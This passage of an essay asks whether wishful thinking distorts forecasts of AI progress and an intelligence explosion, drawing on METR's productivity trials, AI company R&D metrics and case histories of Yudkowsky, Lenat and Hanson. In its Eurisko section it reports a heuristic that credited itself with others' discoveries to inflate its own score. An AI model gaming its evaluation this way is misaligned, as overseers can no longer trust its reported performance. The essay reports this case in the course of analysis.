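Selection also affects which forecasts reach the public. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* uses the example of ten people who each expect AI in a different decade of the century and each write a book about the year 2050. Only those who expect AI before 2050 will mention it, so anyone who collects predictions from the books will find only the early ones. People who expect AI soon are also more worried or excited about it, and publishers prefer surprising claims.

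To estimate the size of this bias, AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, who were asked for a forecast rather than volunteering one. AI researchers interviewed by the blogger Alexander Kruel gave a median date of 2062, against 2051 in public statements by AI researchers. The AGI researchers he interviewed gave a median of 2031, two years earlier than in their public statements. Across seven comparisons, about half of the surveys produced later dates and the rest roughly the same dates. AI Impacts puts the difference at less than ten years. Larger surveys should reduce the problem further. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and checked whether some kinds of researcher had been more willing to reply.

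Famous early predictions about AI were more optimistic than the views of many computer scientists at the time. AI Impacts found only six predictions from before 1980, and all six put AI less than 30 years away, so the best-known pioneers were too optimistic. But Muehlhauser found a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, in which only 27% expected computers to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50. He also found that writers often exaggerate the early hype. The best-known example is a 1970 magazine article that quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, which Minsky denied having said.

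Muehlhauser also noticed that about 70% of the collected forecasts came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and Kruel's interviews. Many of these people knew each other and had read the same arguments. The database therefore contains far fewer independent opinions than forecasts, which makes the tests that found no effect of age and the comparisons between groups less certain.

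### Recent errors in both directions

Newer forecasts are more precise, and the dates for some predictions have already passed. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, describes a takeoff from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project assessed the first year of its own scenario and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as forecast.

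| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

In the scenario, the takeoff begins about 21 months after publication and ends at about 33 months. At 65% of the forecast speed, it would begin at about 32 months and end at about 51, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

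The 65% average depends on how the forecasters combined their results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where the forecasts had done well, so counting every prediction equally would have given an average of 75%. The forecasters averaged by category instead because they thought computing power mattered less than what AI systems could do with it, and this made their record look worse. One result also depends on which version of the forecast they grade. The length of programming task that AI can complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the speed in their model's central forecast, but at only 0.66 times the speed on an erroneous graph they had published.

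Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey on AI progress in 2025 as a way to track whether events are following something like the *AI 2027* view. Respondents predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also predicted only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies earned. A general wish for AI to succeed does not easily explain why they overestimated the benchmark score and underestimated revenue.

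The *AI 2027* team has since changed its forecasts in both directions. During 2025 it moved them later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved one of his median dates, for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project reported slightly earlier dates again in August 2026, and in November it published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". These revisions are only weak evidence against bias. In 2025, someone who ignored bad news would not have moved the dates later, but a forecaster whose estimates were always two years too early could also move them back and forth as news came in.

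Some careful forecasters have predicted slower progress than occurred. Ajeya Cotra built a well-known model that predicts advanced AI from the computing power it would need. A reader comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's later review of the model. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make AI 30% more efficient each year, and Alexander put the true figure at 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow less than 4-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second. Alexander traced the mistake mainly to a paper that had measured progress on an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the improvements. Cotra had said she was least sure of her efficiency estimate.

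AI experts' forecasts do not always err in the same direction. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an older survey in which AI experts had predicted when machines would reach various milestones. The experts placed six milestones too early and six too late, and most of their errors were small.

### Arrival dates and explosions

Nearly all of these forecasts are about when AI will reach a certain level of ability, while the charge of wishful thinking is about what happens after that. Someone can expect human-level AI in 2030 and think it will then improve slowly, or expect it in 2090 and think it will surpass everyone within a week. An early date therefore does not show that the forecaster believes in an intelligence explosion, and a wrong date does not show that the forecaster was wrong about whether one will happen.

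I. J. Good is one of the few people who gave dates for the explosion itself. In 1959 he expected a "really useful artificial brain" in 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, followed by an explosion. In 1962 he wrote that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times more on one equal to a human baby, and then a little more on one equal to the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine and ask it to design its successor. All his dates were too early, as a critic would expect, since he thought human survival depended on the machine. But nobody had built the machine by 1978, so his prediction that it would lead to an explosion was never tested.

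*AI 2027* estimates the two things separately. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the time from full automation of programming to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. A wish for an explosion should shorten these estimates more than any others, but nobody can check them until programming is fully automated. The closest thing to a test so far is the forecast of the leading company's advantage, because a local explosion is more likely if one project is far ahead. *AI 2027* overestimated that advantage, which is the error a wish for a local explosion would produce. But the scenario was written as a warning, so if a wish caused the error, it would have to be a wish to be proved right.

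Only the pioneers before 1980 have a long run of errors in one direction. Even in their case, the records cannot establish that hope caused the errors, because none of these databases includes what the forecasters wanted.

Wishful thinking may be easier to find in how people judge their own records. Armstrong, Sotala and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh asked volunteers to grade the predictions in a 1999 book by Kurzweil, one of the most hopeful writers on the singularity. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. Armstrong and colleagues thought this inaccuracy cast some doubt on his later forecasts.

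## Do AI developers overrate how much AI speeds up their work?

Kurzweil misjudged the accuracy of his old predictions, and programmers can misjudge even work they have just finished. This matters because an intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research, and many AI researchers believe it already does. In early 2025, a trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down, though they thought it had sped them up. AI tools have since improved so much that the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still the best evidence on how well programmers can judge the effect. Nearly all the evidence on researchers at the leading AI companies comes from their employers, and it doesn't show a consistent tendency to overestimate the speedup.

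### How much speed-up an explosion needs

Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish between feedback loops and self-sustaining acceleration. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's output today becomes its input tomorrow. AI has had such loops for a long time, and so, arguably, have most technologies. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI systems can keep speeding up progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate condition from the full automation of AI research, although some writers assume that full automation would guarantee it. Whether the condition is met depends on how strongly each part of the process responds to the others.

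A simple calculation shows why the size of the speed-up matters. Suppose a company's staff and computers stay the same. Each time its AI doubles in ability, the researchers work *s* times as fast, but the next doubling takes *h* times as much work because they have used up the easier ideas. That doubling therefore takes *h*/*s* times as long as the last one.

As an invented example, suppose *h* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If *s* is 2, the next two doublings take 9 months and then less than 7, and progress keeps accelerating. If *s* is 1.2, they take 15 months and then almost 19, and progress slows down. A researcher who believes *s* is 2 when it is really 1.2 will therefore expect an intelligence explosion when progress would actually slow.

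### METR's 2025 trial

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran the trial with 16 developers of open-source software, which anyone may read and modify. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025).

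Each developer listed real tasks the project needed, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, AI could not make them look more productive by producing longer code or splitting one job into several. They recorded their own working times and usually their screens. When they could use AI, most chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running models among the best available at the time.

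The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Before starting, they expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, but after the study they still believed it had reduced the time by 20%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few developers. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, but even the low end is far from the 20% less time that the developers estimated. They misjudged AI's effect even though they could roughly tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it.

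The screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported having to make major changes to the code it produced. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. Four were the AI's unreliability, the size of the projects, the developers' own deep knowledge of them, and unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked. The fifth was over-optimism. AI was optional on the tasks where the coin toss allowed it, so developers could have avoided much of the loss if they had known when it would waste their time.

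The trial does not show that AI slows programmers down in general. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than "AI slows down developers".

### Why the slowdown is out of date

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents (AI systems that can carry out a series of steps on their own). It recruited 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Neither result is statistically distinguishable from no effect.

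METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Leaving out such tasks lowers the measured speed-up, because AI helps most with them. Other developers ran several agents at once and could not easily say how long any one task had taken. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to keep people in the study.

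The developers who expected most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing from the data. The experiment cannot show whether they were right about their own work or as wrong as the developers in the first trial. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside reanalysis, tried to adjust for the missing developers and tasks. It estimated a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

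Programmers' own estimates are far higher. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, taking about 67% less time.

| Period and group | What people believed | What METR measured |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 24% less time beforehand, 20% less afterwards | 19% more time |
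| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | Some reported very large speed-ups | 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | Some reported very large speed-ups | 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more) |
| Early 2026, 349 survey respondents | About 67% less time | Nothing to compare |

The survey also asked how much more valuable AI had made people's work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Value and speed can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of some data in an hour when it would have taken two days by hand. Without AI, the researcher would probably not have built it, because it hardly matters to the project. For AI research, the increase in value is much closer than the increase in speed to what an intelligence explosion depends on.

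Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Respondents also remembered AI making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was finding a slowdown. They were not the developers in the trial, and the question was about value rather than speed, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but the trial gives reason to expect this kind of error.

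The sample was not representative either, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the first trial may have made their estimates more accurate or merely more cautious, and AI may also help less with their work. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

### What the AI companies measure

Few of the people in these studies build the most advanced AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in *When AI builds itself* that public tests cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that this requires evidence from inside the companies. That is reasonable, but it means each company largely measures its own speedup.

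One of the figures Anthropic reports is how much of its code Claude writes, about 80% in the summer of 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, checking by humans then became the bottleneck, which the company described as an example of Amdahl's law. The law says that if a share *p* of the work becomes *f* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the work as a whole becomes

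1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*f*)

times as fast. If writing code takes up 40% of a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.56 times as fast. Even instant code would raise this only to 1.67. A researcher who watches an afternoon's programming shrink to a few minutes could sincerely believe that research has sped up far more than it has.

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 AI collaborates with people and does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", which means it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26%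 of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was fully autonomous.

Anthropic's own models made these ratings from internal records such as Slack messages, which may leave out the thinking that people did before they gave Claude an instruction. The levels are also broad, so a modest improvement in Claude could move many tasks from just below "leads" to just above it. The jump from 1% to 26% therefore does not mean that AI became 26 times as useful.

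The index does not measure speed. If the 26% is a share of working time, Claude's tasks now take no time, and everything else takes as long as before, then by Amdahl's law research would be 1.35 times as fast. The real figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, since people still have to supervise the tasks it leads. Anthropic published the 26% figure, and its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports its tests of that model, finds no sustained twofold acceleration.

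In the same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI itself set the goal and deadline, wrote the definition and made the measurements.

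OpenAI's agents now run for 3.1 working days for every day that its research staff work. This measures effort, not results, since an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful. To find out how often agents succeed, OpenAI used another AI system to classify past sessions, leaving out those whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But even on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human intervened at least once in more than half of the successful sessions.

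OpenAI itself pointed out several of these limits. It said the overall pace of research would probably not keep up with its figures, because the tasks AI does worst would become the bottleneck. Each of its researchers was running more experiments, but they also had far more computing power than in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues' definition of self-sustaining acceleration excludes progress that comes from adding computers. The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, and in September 2026 he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

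### What outsiders found

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on open-ended research questions, which the companies' figures mostly don't measure. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

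Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on one approach may judge a different one harshly. Still, the result fits OpenAI's data, in which high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what agents produce. If agents can build and run experiments but cannot find a promising idea or recognise a dead end, those two tasks will limit the speed of research, however fast the rest becomes. A local explosion that starts from one brilliant theory would need AI to be good at both.

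In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of its models and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey showed little because it was small, its questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

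Anthropic later gave METR access to much more of its private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence. Much of it could also be plausibly interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, people were more prone to wishful thinking when the evidence was ambiguous, so even researchers who can see everything could easily believe what they prefer.

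### Misjudging and wishing

None of these studies measured what people hoped for, so none can show that wishful thinking caused their errors. Programmers in the METR trial overrated AI's help. They may have done so because they wanted it to help, or because they mistook easier work for faster work, since some found that programming with AI took less effort. It is also easy to remember when AI solved a problem in seconds and forget the many minutes spent correcting it elsewhere.

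Outside experts erred more than the developers did. Before the first trial's results came out, Becker and colleagues asked 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning to predict them, offering up to $50 or $100 for accuracy. The economists predicted that AI would reduce working time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts 38%. Some of the machine-learning experts worked at leading AI companies and presumably had more reason to want AI to succeed. If hope had been the main cause of the error, their group should have been more optimistic than the economists. A simpler explanation is that both groups knew of earlier experiments in which AI had sped up programming, by 21% in one and 56% in another. Those experiments used artificial tasks, which turned out to be a poor guide to work on large, familiar projects.

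Researchers could better test for wishful thinking by showing the developers' screen recordings to programmers who had not taken part, and asking how much longer or shorter each task would have been without AI. They would pay all of these viewers for accuracy, and offer a randomly chosen half a bonus if AI turned out to have saved time overall. If the viewers offered the bonus estimated larger time savings, their wish for that result would have caused the difference.

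AI companies' motives are harder to judge because they have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much their models speed up research. A company may exaggerate the speed-up to attract investors. But a large speed-up is also a danger sign, so a company that reports one can expect demands for stricter safeguards or a slower pace. In its system card, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration, a result that would help it argue that Claude was safe but not that Claude was powerful. The result is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that developers see an explosion beginning because they want one, but it does not show that Anthropic was unbiased.

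Some AI developers' public statements also don't fit the simple version of the wishful-thinking argument well. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned about the dangers of faster progress and called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. He did this the same weekend that OpenAI announced its research intern. Anthropic has also called for a way to slow or pause AI development worldwide. A sceptic can reply that warning about dangerously powerful models is a good way to advertise them, but that would only give companies a reason to exaggerate in public, not to believe the exaggeration themselves.

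In at least one case, outside reviewers suspected more progress towards automation than the company had recognised. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

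## Researchers who overrated a theory: case histories

Trials and surveys of programmers record what people believed but not what they hoped for. A few researchers have left evidence of both, and Yudkowsky's is the fullest. He spent six years working towards a superintelligence that, he later concluded, would have killed everyone. By his own account, he held ideas he liked to a lower standard than ideas he disliked, which is motivated reasoning. He gave up the belief that a superintelligence would be good but still expected an intelligence explosion. Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko rewrote its own rules, and Hanson, who expected AI to take centuries, also seem to have trusted a favoured theory too far. There is much less evidence that wishful thinking misled either of them.

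### Yudkowsky and the moral machine

In September 2008, shortly before his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky published a series of posts about his early mistakes. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalls reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at nine. The book was a reply to people who predicted that the Earth would soon run out of resources, and he grew up with a clear idea of which side in such arguments was good. *My Childhood Death Spiral* (2008) gives a more personal reason for his enthusiasm. His parents told him that experience and maturity mattered more than intelligence, often when he thought they were making a bad decision. He concluded that anyone who played down intelligence did not understand it.

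Yudkowsky came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and decided at once to spend his life creating one. That November, he wrote to a mailing list to announce a web page with an "Interim Meaning Of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*). He expected to survive the Singularity and become a superintelligence himself.

He overrated the theory that intelligence brings goodness. When someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as more of the denial he had seen in his parents. He had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and nobody can explain a moral dilemma to a chimpanzee, so he thought a far greater intelligence would be far more moral. He was generalising from one human mind to every possible mind.

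In 1997 he built a formal argument on top of this intuition, which he reconstructs in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Suppose that life has a meaning with probability *p*, and that if it has none, every outcome is worth zero. The expected advantage of building a superintelligence over not building one is then

*p* × (value of building − value of not building, if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

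Yudkowsky argued that the possibility that life is meaningless adds zero to the value of any option, so it cannot affect the choice. If life does have a meaning, he reasoned, people have argued about it for thousands of years without success, so they need a superintelligence to find it. He answered the objection that the machine would wipe out humanity by saying that either this would be the right thing to do, or nothing is right and there is no reason to object.

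The cancellation is sound. As he later pointed out, any value shared by all outcomes would cancel in the same way. His mistake was to take the first term to be positive. He assumed that any mind that worked out what was right would feel bound to do it, but a machine could understand human morality perfectly without being motivated to act on it. He also thought his proof made precise definitions of "intelligence" and "meaning" unnecessary, but such definitions might have exposed the assumption.

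Yudkowsky had described how people come to overrate a theory in an earlier essay, *Affective Death Spirals* (2007). Someone uses a favoured theory to explain many things, and each explanation feels like a confirmation. As they grow more confident in the theory, they become quicker to doubt evidence against it and to apply it elsewhere. Strong admiration makes this worse through the *halo effect*, the tendency to assume that a person with one good quality has others too. Yudkowsky compared the process to nuclear fission, which he later also used to illustrate self-improving AI. Mild admiration dies away because each round produces less than the one before, while intense admiration keeps growing. His own admiration for intelligence grew until he believed that even the speed of light would not limit a superintelligence.

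Psychologists have often found the halo effect in judgements of people. His account of how admiration for an idea multiplies is a guess, and the essay has no measurements to support it. But the account does explain why a person who likes a theory for one reason starts crediting it with unrelated virtues, which ordinary wishful thinking doesn't explain.

Yudkowsky found his error by rethinking his proposals, not through an experiment. In 2000 he began technical work on how to give an AI a morality, as a backup plan in case life turned out to be meaningless. With a backup, he could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and later 20%, without feeling that the future was lost. He thinks this also slowed him down, because each small admission let him repair his arguments. In 2001 he still meant to start programming as soon as his institute had enough money. In late 2002, after he better understood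 how a machine searches for ways to achieve a goal, he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done. He writes in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that he "already knew how" he could have been so stupid, because he had spent six years avoiding the conclusion.

He denies that his liking for intelligence or his love of technology was the ultimate flaw. He says neither could have misled him if he had attacked his own position as hard as he attacked other people's. He had been asking "Am I allowed to believe?" about conclusions he liked and "Am I forced to believe?" about those he disliked. His account still concedes that his preferences contributed, because they decided which question he asked. They were not enough by themselves to cause the mistake, but without them he would have had no reason to apply two standards.

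He took so long to stop mostly because he did not want to say that he wasn't ready to write code. People in the field lost respect for anyone who said so, and he had absorbed that attitude himself. Hope played a smaller part, though he allows that he may have been reluctant to slow down on the way to something so important.

A message from the time, *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), provides some check on these memories. Yudkowsky wrote that his vision of the future had been "suspiciously malleable to my own desires", because it had promised that he would survive and be upgraded. He thought a good philosophy should sometimes contradict its holder. He now accepted that superintelligent beings might take humans apart for their atoms, but he was still sure that they would be ethical. He also wrote that his dedication hardly depended on whether he put the probability of the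 unpleasant outcomes at 0% or 90%.

So he had noticed the bias four years before he noticed the error. He corrected the part of his forecast that concerned his own reward, but not the theory behind his plan, which was that intelligence brings goodness. He may have trusted the plan more afterwards, since he could now tell himself that it did not depend on his wishes.

His belief in the power of intelligence changed much less. In 2008 he no longer expected a superintelligence to travel faster than light unless physics allowed it, but he still thought intelligence could transform the world. Years later, he told Horgan that good outcomes would take hard work that the key people might have no immediate incentive to do. Some of his reasons for expecting an intelligence explosion would also apply even if it were unpleasant. He noted, for example, that computer chess had not run into diminishing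 returns once programs passed the human level.

A critic can say that both beliefs grew out of the same admiration and that Yudkowsky re-examined only one of them properly. Still, he went on believing in an explosion after he had stopped hoping for one. His other early forecasts suggest a different weakness. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the researcher Ben Garfinkel points out that the young Yudkowsky also expected nanotechnology to kill everyone within about a decade. Garfinkel sees a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, which would explain the terrible forecasts as well as the wonderful ones. Wishful thinking would explain only the wonderful ones.

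### Lenat, Eurisko and Cyc

Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to build programs that would make discoveries on their own. His first, AM, started in the mid-1970s with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and some 250 *heuristics*, or rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It soon rediscovered numbers, multiplication and primes, but then stopped finding much of interest. Lenat thought AM's rules suited its starting concepts but worked badly on later ones. He hoped a program that could also discover new rules would not get stuck in the same way.

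Lenat developed Eurisko over the next few years. It stored its heuristics in the same form as the rest of its knowledge, so a heuristic could inspect and change other heuristics or itself. Its best-known success came in *Traveller*, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a fixed budget. Eurisko simulated battles between designs and adjusted them, while Lenat weeded out its poor ideas. Its strange fleet, with many small, slow and heavily armed ships, won the American championship in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%.

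One of Eurisko's new heuristics showed how self-modification can go wrong. The program scored each heuristic on the discoveries it had helped to make. The new one looked for discoveries that already had high scores and added its own name to their list of creators. Its score rose almost to the maximum, though it had discovered nothing.

Eurisko did not produce an intelligence explosion. Each improvement led, on average, to less than one further improvement (*k* was below one, in Yudkowsky's analogy to a nuclear pile), and Lenat had to keep helping it.

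*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), by Lenat and John Seely Brown, explained much of what had happened. AM represented each concept as a short program in Lisp and made new concepts by slightly changing these programs. For example, it had a test of whether two lists are identical, which compared their first items and then compared the rest in the same way. Deleting the comparison of items left a test of whether two lists have the same length, and this led AM to the idea of number. Small changes to short Lisp programs often produce meaningful mathematics because Lisp is itself close to mathematics, but small changes to long programs mostly produce nonsense. AM had therefore owed much of its success to a lucky fit between Lisp and mathematics, which Lenat had mistaken for a general method of discovery.

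His second lesson was that programs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge. People learn new things by building on what they already know, and a program with no common sense has little to build on. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand in a logical language, for example that people who have died do not buy things. He planned for this to take about ten years. He expected that once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would be able to read and learn the rest for itself.

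Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about Eurisko in 2008. Yudkowsky thought it had stalled because it lacked insight, by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of the bad options when they look for an improvement. Eurisko changed its rules either blindly or by following other simple rules, so access to its own workings helped it little. He thought Eurisko's creator, Lenat, was wasting his life on Cyc. In an earlier essay he had imagined engineers who do not understand addition and try to build a calculator by entering sums one at a time, such as seven plus six is thirteen. They could go on for ever, because they need the procedure that generates the answers. Hanson replied, in a post called "I Heart CYC", that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take seriously the lesson Lenat had learned from it. He found it reasonable to believe, as Lenat did, that architecture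 was overrated and that AI mainly lacked knowledge.

Yudkowsky and Hanson each explained Eurisko's failure in a way that supported the theory he already held, and the failure of this one program was compatible with both theories. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter most and concluded that Eurisko lacked them. Hanson thought a mind consists of a great many useful parts, and he agreed with Lenat that Eurisko had too few.

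Language models have since shown that each of them was partly right, because the models depend on a great deal of knowledge but nobody has to enter it by hand. Lenat worked on Cyc until he died in 2023, when it contained tens of millions of statements. It found some commercial uses, but it never became able to teach itself by reading, which had been his plan. In one of his last papers, he and Gary Marcus argued that language models reason unreliably and could benefit from explicit knowledge of the kind Cyc contains.

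It is hard to say whether hope misled Lenat. He clearly wanted a program that would go on discovering things by itself, and both of his theories promised one. But he and Brown published a damaging analysis of his own most famous work soon after its greatest success, which people attached to a theory don't usually do. He was less willing to give up on Cyc, and continued for almost thirty years after the original deadline. By then he had staff, customers and a reputation to consider, and a large collection of knowledge does become more useful as it grows. Any of these could have kept him going even if hope hadn't distorted his judgement.

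The engineer Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had hoped for a similar kind of feedback among people. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) proposed that a team build tools to help people think, and then use them to build better tools. Hanson asked in 2008 why Engelbart had not taken over the world, if improvements that feed on themselves are so powerful. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart had overestimated how much tools could improve human thinking, because most thinking happens in parts of the brain that people cannot observe or adjust. A mouse or a linked document changes only how people handle the results of that thinking. Yudkowsky also thought Engelbart had imagined how someone as clever as himself would use a computer, when his tools could not make other people that clever. On this account Engelbart misunderstood the mind, and an engineer without great hopes for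 his tools could have made the same mistake.

### Hanson and brain emulation

Hanson has a favoured theory of his own, about a different kind of AI from the one most people in this debate expect. An *emulation* is a computer model of a particular person's brain, made by scanning the brain in enough detail that the model behaves as the person would. Hanson wrote about a world of emulations as early as 1994 and published a book on it, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. He compares the idea to running old software on a new machine, which programmers can do by imitating the old machine, even if nobody remembers how the software works. If a mind is a tangle of many useful parts, copying a mind should be easier than designing one.

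He thought emulations might arrive within about a century. In 2017 he wrote that AI without emulation was several centuries away.

For the longer estimate, Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had moved towards human ability over the previous twenty years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. He preferred this method to asking researchers to predict a date, because they know the recent past of their own subject much better than the future of the whole field.

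Nobody can be sure Hanson's forecast is wrong until human-level AI arrives or several centuries pass. But from 2017 to 2026, at the rate he assumed, AI should have covered only about 2% to 5% of the distance to human level. In that time language models went from producing a few passable sentences to writing most of Anthropic's code. Although programming is one speciality among many and the remaining distance may be longer than it looks, his assumption of steady progress has done badly. A small informal survey of past progress could not show that one method was about to improve many specialities together, and his theory of intelligence gave him no reason to expect it.

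Emulation has moved much more slowly. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a map of connections is still far from a working copy of a mind. Emulation no longer looks likely to arrive first, though this doesn't refute a forecast that spans a century.

Hanson's concessions in 2022 and 2023 were about the size of advances, not their timing. He still doubts that a local explosion is likely. In more recent writing on falling birth rates, he warns that a shrinking population could nearly halt innovation for generations, and he does not assume that human-level AI will arrive in time to prevent this.

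Hanson had a stake in the order of events. If ordinary AI comes before brain emulation, *The Age of Em* describes a world that will probably never exist. He forecast about one century for emulation, the route he favoured, and several for ordinary AI. Someone testing for wishful thinking would look for this pattern, but he gave a technical reason for the gap, which was that copying something does not require understanding it. Machine-learning researchers, many of whom had no interest in emulation, also gave late dates. When Grace and colleagues surveyed them in 2016, the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task in 45 years, but those asked about the automation of every occupation gave a median of 122 years.

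A general dislike of rapid change can't explain his forecast either. He rejected one route to very fast growth but spent years describing another. The emulation economy in his book doubles in size about every month, which is faster than many advocates of an intelligence explosion have predicted for the world economy.

### What the cases leave out

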